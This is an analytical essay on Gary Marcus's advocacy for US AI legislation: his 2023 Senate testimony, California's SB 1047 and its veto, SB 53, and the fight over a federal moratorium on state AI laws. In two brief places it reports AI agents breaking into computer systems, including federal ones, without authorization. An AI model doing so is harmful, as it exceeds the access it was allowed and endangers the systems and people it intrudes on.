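# Gary Marcus's positions on US AI legislation, from SB 1047 to federal preemption

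## What Marcus has asked lawmakers to do

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and one of the most persistent US advocates of binding AI laws. He wrote his dissertation on how children learn the English past tense and how their learning differs from that of neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots. He later founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he began to focus more on policy. He testified before the Senate in 2023, published a book of proposals in 2024, backed California's SB 1047 (a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models), and opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

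He is also a well-known sceptic about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text from statistical patterns in their training data. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the 2023 hearing, he says that "we're not that close" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and guesses that it is fifty years away. Marcus thinks the technology is overrated but still wants strong laws for it, because he sees its unreliability as the danger. Even a system that isn't clever can do plenty of damage if it makes things up and a company releases it to a hundred million people. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up.

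The technical half of that argument is out of date. Marcus told Hendrix that chatbots could not reason through a simple river-crossing puzzle, and present systems can do far more than that. This does not undermine the legal half, because harm from capable systems is at least as good a reason for law as harm from shoddy ones. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) describes a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems without authorization, including systems at several federal agencies.

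### Liability, preemption and capture

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A court decides who pays after someone is hurt and sues. Regulation, as used here, sets rules that bind a company before anyone is hurt, and an agency usually enforces them. Most American liability law is state law. Congress can add to it by creating a federal right of action, which lets people sue under a federal statute. It can also make that right private, so that injured people don't have to wait for the government to act.

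Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Otherwise, states may pass their own laws on safety and consumer protection. Congress can therefore set a minimum that states may exceed, set a ceiling that they may not, or leave the subject to them. It has mostly left online privacy to the states, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained at the 2023 hearing that Congress had never established federal preemption there. AI is in a similar position. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that states and cities have been considering their own rules while the Trump administration has been passive and Congress inactive.

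Regulatory capture is the control of a regulator by the industry it regulates. It rarely requires bribery, because agencies depend on companies for expertise, staff move back and forth between the two, and regulators hear from companies far more often than from the public. Large firms may even welcome a demanding regulator if smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

### The 2023 Senate hearing

Marcus testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also endorsed a licensing agency, and Christina Montgomery of IBM, who did not. In his opening statement, Marcus described the big companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and asked why anyone should. He wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. He also suggested an international body for AI safety, modeled on the physics laboratory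 CERN.

Senator Dick Durbin asked Marcus which existing part of government could handle AI. Marcus said several agencies could help, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission, but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization. He argued that the risks were numerous and the field moved fast, so someone needed the technical staff to follow it full time. He contrasted this with relying on existing law and letting each agency act on its own.

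Senator John Kennedy then demanded specifics. Marcus asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for drugs; a nimble agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them; and public funding for research into trustworthy AI, since industry was mostly paying to make models bigger. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the developer would have to make a safety case showing why the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge whether it had done enough. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. Its makers would have had to satisfy an outside body about cybersecurity before deploying it widely.

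Montgomery objected that government should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that existing regulators already had authority in their own domains. She also argued that building a new agency might delay action on present risks. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and statutory powers, and Montgomery agreed.

One of Marcus's remarks that day is awkward for his later positions. Arguing for global coordination, he told Durbin that companies would struggle if every jurisdiction had its own policies. If Missouri and California had different rules, he said, a company would have to train expensive models again for each state. Opponents of state AI laws now make much the same complaint about a patchwork of rules. The premise was shaky even then, because a rule about testing or disclosure doesn't require a company to train a second model.

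### Hawley's alternative

The sharpest challenge came from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican. Marcus (2026) reprints the exchange at length in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* because he thinks the same argument has come back.

Hawley began by saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", as they had in America for a hundred years. He asked why Congress shouldn't instead create a broad federal right of action, so that anyone harmed by generative AI, for example by medical or election misinformation, could sue individually or in a class action. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. Hawley answered that no federal right guaranteed them a day in court over this technology.

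Marcus replied that existing laws predated AI and didn't cover enough, and that Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and be too slow. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways it would, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley's best point was that the threat of a lawsuit influences companies long before a verdict, and he asked how IBM would like to face a suit for $100 billion.

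Marcus said he did not want to take litigation off the table, but he described gaps in existing law. Copyright law had no settled answer for AI, he said, and the law had no way of thinking about wholesale misinformation, where a foreign or local actor might produce billions of pieces of it. Laws on market manipulation might apply to some cases, but often nobody would know which law applied. It was also unclear whether AI systems were covered by Section 230, the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had said this was difficult because a chatbot generates content, while a platform only reproduces it.

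Marcus's argument about gaps in existing law is weaker than it looks, because Hawley was proposing a new law, which could fill them. Wholesale misinformation is the exception, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with an identifiable injury and a defendant within the court's reach, and a flood of falsehoods from abroad may involve neither. On speed, Marcus was right that verdicts are slow, but Hawley was right that the threat of a lawsuit can deter companies before any verdict. That deterrence weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could ever pay, as it might in the worst AI accidents. Marcus could have made this argument against Hawley but didn't.

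Nor, in that exchange, did he take up capture.

### "Taming Silicon Valley"

Marcus turned the testimony into a programme in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024. He told Hendrix that he had wanted to keep the list as short as possible and ended up with about eleven proposals. They include data privacy, liability, several layers of independent oversight, transparency (above all about training data), and a duty to test risks and benefits before wide release. He also wants tax incentives for AI that benefits society.

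Some of Marcus's requests aim to change the direction of AI research. He believes that investors have put too much money into making neural networks ever larger and too little into other approaches. He wants the government to fund research into forms of AI that might be easier to control, as it has long funded research in medicine and aeronautics. This proposal depends more on his technical judgement than the others do. If larger neural networks keep producing results, his argument that investors chose the wrong approach gets weaker, though the argument for public research into control does not.

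The agency remains central to Marcus's proposals. In the book he calls it the single best thing Congress could do, and he told Hendrix, expanding on a point he had only touched on in 2023, that legislatures can't write a new statute each time one model replaces another. Nobody expects senators to review the trial data for Wegovy, the weight-loss drug; the FDA employs people who can. He praised the FTC, then under Lina Khan, for doing what it could with its existing powers, but called the general arrangement "muddling through". He gave defamation as an example of a gap in the arrangement, because the law usually considers the speaker's intent and a machine has no intent.

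Marcus did not expect to get a new agency soon. It would encroach on the responsibilities of many existing agencies, and he recalled how difficult it had been to set up the Department of Homeland Security.

### Autumn 2026

By September 2026, some bills before Congress went further than Marcus did. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In his announcement, Sanders spoke of an immediate global pause on advanced AI development. Andrew Curran, who posts AI news on X, described harsher terms: a pause on all AI development in the United States, a ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and twenty years in prison for violators.

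In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) reproduces both posts, accepts the first and opposes the bill. He argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance, and he worries that authoritarians could game the rules. He also thinks it dwells on hypothetical future risks at the expense of present ones, a complaint he made in 2024 about talk of AI takeover. But he says a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, may be necessary until regulation and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) are in much better shape.

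Instead of the ban, he recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It would allow narrow tools, as well as systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers who wanted to combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy than that would first have to show, with high assurance, that they could adequately align, control and oversee the system. "A capable independent authority" would judge whether they had. Marcus prefers this to a ban, which only an act of Congress could end, because it gives companies a standard to meet and so a reason to do the safety research.

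The clause requires the safety case he described to Hirono in 2023, but before development rather than before release. It is a better design than a flat ban, but it still faces more of his own objections than he suggests. Someone still has to measure "generality" and decide what lies significantly below the frontier, which raises the benchmarking problem again. As an American statute, it would be just as unilateral as a ban. And if no developer can yet give high assurance, the clause is in practice a pause with no end date, though not a permanent ban.

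Two weeks later, in his essay of 17 September, Marcus answered an argument against regulating AI companies. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, had said in an interview that companies should be liable for the damage their AI does, and had used this as a reason not to regulate them. David Sacks, another investor, had shared the interview. Marcus agreed about liability but called the choice between liability and regulation a false dichotomy. He pointed out that commercial aviation has both and needs both, and he saw no reason AI should be different. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, extended the comparison to cars, drugs and financial services, where government sets standards, verifies compliance and investigates incidents, and companies are also liable.

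The analogy shows that regulation and liability can coexist, which is all Marcus needs to answer Lonsdale. But he goes further, writing that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. Courts decided negligence cases long before safety agencies existed, by asking what a sensible person would have done. A written standard makes such a case easier to win, but the case can still be worth bringing without one.

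President Trump instead announced an agreement on 29 September under which the leading companies would "self-police" (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). Izaguirre describes its steps as voluntary. Marcus gave his opinion on television that evening in a PBS News segment whose title, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), fairly states his position since 2023. On 5 October former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council about a reckless culture at the companies. Marcus was on Fox Business the same day, and Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports his warning that AI will cost lives and that the White House's approach leaves infrastructure vulnerable.

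### Has he answered the capture objection?

When Marcus returned to the Hawley exchange in 2026, he said Hawley had since become a firm champion of both liability and regulation. That may be so, but Hawley's change of mind doesn't make agencies any harder for industry to capture.

Marcus's programme partly answers this concern. He wants outside scientists to review the safety case, so that the agency would not depend entirely on what the companies tell it. He wants the companies to disclose more, so that other people could check the agency's work. He would also keep lawsuits available, so that victims could still seek redress if the regulator became lenient. Together, these measures are a real improvement on the lone agency that Hawley attacked.

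Marcus's favourite comparisons, aviation and the FDA, show where his proposals could fail. Aviation has a strong regulator and heavy liability, but it still produced the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts most state-law suits over the safety of a medical device that has received the FDA's full premarket approval. If Congress wrote an AI statute on that pattern, approval by an agency captured by industry would also block most state lawsuits over harms the agency had failed to prevent.

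At the 2023 hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether there were people qualified to administer the rules Altman was proposing. Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations.

Marcus's best reply to the worry about regulatory capture is probably the agreement of 29 September. A country that doesn't build an agency for fear of capture may end up with companies that supervise themselves, which is also what capture leads to. This reply works better against people who want no regulation than against Hawley's 2023 position, since Hawley proposed jury trials as an alternative. To answer Hawley, Marcus would need to say who appoints the "capable independent authority", who pays for it, how soon its staff may go to work for the companies, and whether people could still sue after it gives its approval.

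## SB 1047 and the dispute over what the bill said

California came close to answering some of those questions in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan for catastrophes, created a state board to help oversee them, and let the attorney general sue them. Marcus supported the bill, argued publicly with one of its best-known opponents, and kept supporting it after amendments he disliked. Much of the dispute was about what the bill said, and a good part of that can be settled by reading the texts.

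### Who had to do what

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of a "covered model". Until 2027 that meant a model whose training both took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would revise the operation counts every year, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

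The bill's duties concerned "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same level of harm counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime for a person. The bill also covered other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

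Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement for the attorney general. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

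The standard throughout was "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. The bill listed evidence for a court to consider: how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison could help a careless developer if similar developers were also careless, though no single factor was conclusive.

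Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue a developer for endangering the public. The bill did not include the private right of action Hawley had wanted in 2023, but injured people kept any claims they had under existing law.

### The letter to Fei-Fei Li

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern boom in image recognition. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (6 August 2024), Li argued that the bill would punish developers, cripple open-source software and hold back university research. Marcus replied with an open letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the bill as it stood on 18 June. Legislators amended the bill again on 3 July, so some of the wording may have changed before Li and Marcus wrote.

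Li's first complaint was that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse, along with the culprit, although no developer can predict every use of a model. Marcus answered that the bill didn't require developers to do so. He said it covered a short list of catastrophes and required only "reasonable safeguards" against them, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily at the White House and in Seoul.

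Marcus was right about the scope, but Li was right that responsibility could fall on the original developer. The June text required a developer to guard against critical harm from copies of its model, including copies that others had lightly fine-tuned. Marcus also understated the duty. The developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and the developer could not release the model if such a risk remained. The text specified that reasonable assurance didn't mean certainty.

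Li also objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". Open-source developers let anyone download and modify their models, and Li feared that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. Marcus thought the requirement stopped applying once an open model had left its developer's control. The committee read it the same way and promised that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

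The bill's wording was less clear than that promise. The June version defined a "full shutdown" as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The second item did not mention control, which gave Li some excuse for her reading. But Marcus's reading was better, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A copy on a student's laptop, outside the developer's control, therefore came under the third item and was exempt from the shutdown duty. The final text added the missing words to the second item.

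Li also said the bill would hurt universities and "little tech". Marcus pointed to the $100 million threshold and said companies able to spend that much are "not exactly" little. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that more public investment could lift them over it. The June text could still have covered smaller companies that fine-tuned models, because it set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold would cost about $30 million, far more than a budding coder could spend. But that cost would fall as computing got cheaper, and the bill had no $10 million minimum for fine-tuning until the amendments of 15 August.

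Marcus's letter doesn't answer the better, indirect version of Li's argument about universities. Students learn on models that large companies give away, and those companies may stop giving them away if they face liability for what strangers do with them. After the amendments, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company that releases its code can't track what other people change, so compliance would remain a significant burden. No one knows how many open models the bill would have kept from being released.

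Marcus ended by complaining that Li said she favored AI governance but offered no concrete way to deal with mass casualties or large cyberattacks. The complaint was fair, since Li had offered to work with Wiener on a different bill without saying what it should contain.

### The August amendments

On 15 August, Wiener accepted a long list of changes, many along lines suggested by Anthropic. Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, wrote that the day had broken his heart. He quoted technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary of the damage. The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The bill would no longer create a new state agency or require safety testing to be certified under penalty of perjury, and it now called for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance".

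The change of standard matters more than the similar wording suggests. Reasonable assurance requires a developer to have good grounds for thinking its model safe enough, while reasonable care requires it to act as a sensible company would. If nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, a developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to give reasonable assurance. Marcus, who noted that he was the son of a lawyer but not one himself, thought reasonable care "somewhat weak" and expected very rich companies to defeat it easily.

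Véliz's summary overstates what the amendments did to the agency. They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, which would have collected developers' certificates and advised the attorney general on violations. But they kept the Board of Frontier Models, expanded it from five members to nine, and gave it power to approve the regulations that updated the thresholds. The governor and legislative leaders would appoint its members, none of whom could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. These provisions partly address the worry about capture, although one seat was reserved for the AI industry and the conflict rules did not cover jobs members took after leaving the board.

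Removing the perjury clause weakened the bill only to a limited extent. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that existing law on false documents would still apply to companies' statements to the attorney general. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also lists changes that strengthened the bill, which Marcus leaves out. Auditors would face binding rules and penalties for lying. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, rather than only send them to the state. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this kind of transparency its main addition to existing law.

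### A skipped test, before and after a disaster

Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing to train a model. It promises in its protocol to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The company is behind schedule, so it skips the test and releases the model.

Under the June text, the company has broken its duty to follow its own protocol, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty even if no one has been harmed. The penalty can be up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor. Counting only computing costs, the maximum is $12 million. An officer who knowingly certifies compliance falsely risks a perjury charge. The committee's summary also lists stronger remedies, including injunctions, deletion of the model, damages and a full shutdown, but says that "these remedies" require harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It is unclear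 whether that condition covers an ordinary injunction.

Under the final text, the $12 million penalty is available only if skipping the test creates an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order the test or halt the release, because the injunction clause has no such condition. Marcus therefore overstated the bill's limits when he wrote that the amended version was basically usable only after something really bad had happened, though he may have been nearly right in practice. California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, as Calvin notes, and a skipped test provides little evidence of what a model can do. The attorney general would also have to learn about the skipped test, most likely from the annual audit or an employee.

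Suppose attackers use the model to bring down the grid and cause $600 million in damage. Both texts let the attorney general seek damages as well as a penalty. The June text also lists deletion and full shutdown as possible orders. The final text instead lets the court grant any relief it finds appropriate, and expressly allows punitive damages. The skipped test would become central to the case, because the final text makes a developer's failure to follow its protocol relevant to whether it took reasonable care. The company would argue that the test would have missed the danger, or that the attackers would have managed without the model. If the company lost, the $12 million penalty would be only 2 percent of the damage, so nearly all of the deterrent comes from the damages.

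### Why Marcus still wanted it signed

Marcus thought the bill would do some good even if the state never penalized anyone. He wrote that it would be worthwhile if the prospect of a penalty made one company think harder about its actions. He also liked the message that a court would look at the quality of a company's safety work. His example of a company that should have known better and failed to act was Ford, whose 1970s Pinto had a fuel tank prone to catch fire in rear-end collisions.

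Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, told Marcus that the bill mostly clarified liability that AI developers already had. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. This is a sensible argument. If the liability already existed, though, supporters could expect only a modest gain from restating it, and opponents were wrong to call it a new burden.

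The whistleblower protections were less modest. They barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported evidence of an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. They applied even when the model wasn't a covered model and the employer had broken no law. Marcus called them critical, citing former OpenAI employees.

The argument Marcus ranked highest was that if the bill failed, people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins", and later state and federal efforts to regulate AI would suffer.

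Marcus still considered the bill inadequate. It did little about harms below $500 million, and he worried that legislators would pass it and consider AI dealt with. He wanted further laws on bias, disinformation, defamation and privacy, among other things. He also wanted federal legislation, because he thought a patchwork of state rules could stifle AI.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The vote was 49 to 15 according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, or 48 to 16 according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate agreed to the final version the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after heavy lobbying from both sides.

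In his message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, Newsom agreed that California should act before a major catastrophe and might have to act alone, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

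Marcus told KQED's *California Blinks* that the bill had been watered down and that its value was primarily symbolic. He said the veto signaled to Silicon Valley that it could cause "enormous chaos" and that probably nobody would make it clean up. "Symbolic" fits the argument from precedent, and perhaps the one from deterrence, but it otherwise understates the bill's value, because published protocols, yearly audits and whistleblower protections would have let outsiders learn more about the companies.

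### Hypothetical risks, model size and hype

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San José, wrote to Wiener that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Marcus quoted this criticism with some sympathy because he also thought the bill was too narrow. But its narrowness was a reason to pass other bills as well, and California did. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, by KQED's count. Wiener responded to the word "hypothetical" by saying that people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier. Later events have supported this answer. The break-ins by AI agents that preceded the New York City Council's 2026 hearing fell far short of critical harm, but they were the kind of event the bill's cyberattack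 clause anticipated.

Newsom's point about size is partly right. Training costs fall, so a model as capable as the best of 2024 will eventually cost less than $100 million to train and no longer be covered by the bill. The state agency could have revised the threshold for computing operations but not the dollar figure, and a model had to meet both to be covered, so the legislature would eventually have had to update the bill. But this is a weak reason for a veto, because the threshold determined which developers had to check for danger and spared startups the cost of checking. Mowshowitz noticed that Newsom had warned weeks earlier of a chilling effect on small developers and was now rejecting the bill for leaving them out. Regulating by use also has a weakness, because a developer that releases a general-purpose model for download can't control what people use it for.

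The objection that should trouble Marcus most is that the bill endorsed hype. He had said for years that language models were overrated, yet he supported a bill about models that might cause mass casualties. One reader commented beneath his August essay that the bill gave the hype "government certification". Lemley thought people were confusing AI that sounds intelligent with AI that is intelligent. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto as a defeat for science fiction. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he also criticized the bill for regulating technology instead of applications.

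The bill's supporters invited this criticism. The Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning about human extinction and described models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the bill's requirements were more cautious. A developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause a critical harm, and one that found no such risk would have had to do little beyond paperwork and an audit. Marcus could support that while doubting that any current model was dangerous. The sceptics' technical arguments are now as outdated as Marcus's own.

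### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act can test

Marcus ended his August essay by predicting that once the bill became law, innovation would "continue just fine", no major tech company would leave California, and the warnings of the bill's opponents, especially those of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would be discredited. The bill was vetoed, so these predictions were never tested.

Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, had suggested that the bill could serve as a model even if it failed, and it did. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to help lead the state's work on AI guardrails. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York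 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 also concentrates on the biggest developers, which makes Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 look odd. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators amended SB 53 late in the 2025 session to require full safety frameworks only from large developers, require a lighter transparency report from those making less than $500 million, and reduce the $10 million maximum penalty. The final maximum was $1 million.

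The leading developers have kept releasing stronger models since SB 53 took effect. This is evidence against the view that any state safety law would halt innovation, and to that extent Marcus was right. It can't confirm his prediction about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks the duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and compulsory audit that SB 1047's opponents expected to harm innovation. We also can't tell from rich companies' releases whether a startup never got going or a developer decided against an open release.

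New York will add less than one might hope. Few leading developers are headquartered there, and the RAISE Act applies to models that companies based elsewhere deploy in the state, so a developer would gain very little by moving out.

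## The case against stopping state AI laws

Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 federal budget bill, would have placed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state and city AI laws. If it had survived, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have had any force. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. A few days earlier, Marcus and a group of state legislators had opposed the clause in a letter, which is his most detailed case for letting states regulate AI.

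### What the House passed

The moratorium text reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Automated decision systems included any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, so an ordinary credit score would probably count. States could still have passed AI laws, but not enforced them.

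The bill had two exceptions. One exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. The other exempted laws that helped AI, for instance by simplifying permits, and also mentioned generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology that does the same job. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, argued for the moratorium and read the mention of general laws as protecting ordinary consumer and civil rights law. The drafting doesn't quite support that reading, because the word "and" joins the conditions, so a general law literally qualified only if its main purpose was also to help AI. A court would probably have avoided that result, since judges often presume that Congress doesn't mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes this clear.

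In a budget bill, the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes that most contested bills need, but it had to concern the budget. According to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, insisted that it did, because the moratorium was a condition for spending $500 million on the government's own computer systems.

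### The letter and the Constitution

Marcus wrote the letter with Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland. Seven Democratic legislators from six other states also signed it. A shorter version, Hester and Marcus (2025), *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, appeared in Lawfare on 19 May. In June, 260 Republican state lawmakers, 259 Democrats and an independent signed another letter against the moratorium.

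Hester and Marcus thought the moratorium "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution doesn't delegate to the United States. But the Constitution delegates power over commerce among the states, which plainly includes a California company's sale of a chatbot in all fifty. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over state law. The signatories addressed this in a parenthesis, where they predicted that defenders of the bill would raise interstate commerce and that "years of lawsuits will ensue".

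A better argument against the moratorium rests on the Supreme Court's holding that Congress may not command state governments to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting but didn't itself forbid anyone to bet. The moratorium looked similar because it restricted the states and set no rules for AI companies. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reads *Murphy* as barring federal prohibitions on state lawmaking, and Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that excluding the states so completely strained the limits of preemption.

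Riggs gives the most careful reply in *Moratoria After Murphy*. The Supreme Court warned in *Murphy* against judging a preemption clause by its phrasing. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also orders states not to "enact or enforce" certain laws, and the Court treats that as giving airlines a right to operate free of them. Riggs argues that Congress could give AI companies the same kind of right, and that it doesn't have to set its own rules first. Courts already strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed nothing, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois rule about truck mudflaps. Congress can surely do the same by statute. Riggs still thinks that preempting state laws without a federal standard would be a bad idea.

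Riggs is probably right about most of the moratorium, but the Tenth Amendment argument is stronger for rules on how a state's own agencies buy and use commercial AI, which the letter doesn't single out. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out that the clause would also have blocked these rules, such as a Maryland law that requires agencies to assess the impact of high-risk systems. It is hard to describe a federal law that stops Maryland from supervising its own purchases as anything but a command to the state.

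### Which laws would have fallen

The signatories were right that the moratorium would have prevented Colorado from enforcing its 2024 act, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. They were also right that the moratorium would have blocked a law like SB 1047, though ordinary negligence suits would probably have continued.

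They wrote that twenty states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns and that the moratorium would automatically block those laws. This became partly outdated before the House voted, when the moratorium's drafters added the exception for criminal penalties, as the privacy association IAPP reported. The exception would have let states keep prosecuting election deepfakes as crimes, but not enforce laws that relied on fines or lawsuits.

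Hester and Marcus were wrong to write that the moratorium would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation. Most privacy law applies to a company because it holds personal data, whatever software it uses. Even Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who had every reason to make the damage sound large, thought the moratorium was unlikely to undo whole privacy laws. The parts at risk were those on automated decisions. By her list, seventeen states let people opt out of profiling, in which a computer evaluates such things as their finances, health or reliability. Losing those protections would have been serious, and the signatories could have made their point by citing that risk.

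### What the polls asked

The letter opens by citing public opinion polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, had found that 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency for AI. The Pew Research Center had found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that 67 percent doubted government oversight would be sufficient or timely.

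None of these questions, as the signatories report them, was about preemption. Someone who wants a federal agency might be happy if Congress created one and then blocked state AI laws. The 67 percent may distrust Washington and want the states as a backup, or they may distrust the states as well. By its end, the letter describes the 82 percent as Americans "who think AI needs oversight", which is a different and easier thing to agree with. The polls do count against this moratorium, because people who want more oversight would presumably dislike a law that removed some and put nothing in its place. To learn more, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between state laws and a single federal law.

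### Ninety-nine to one

According to LawAI, a research institute, the moratorium's supporters scaled it back in the Senate. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five, and applied it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money. The last change gave it a different constitutional basis, since a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the money. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who had lamented the lack of federal privacy law at the 2023 hearing, cosponsored the five-year compromise and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

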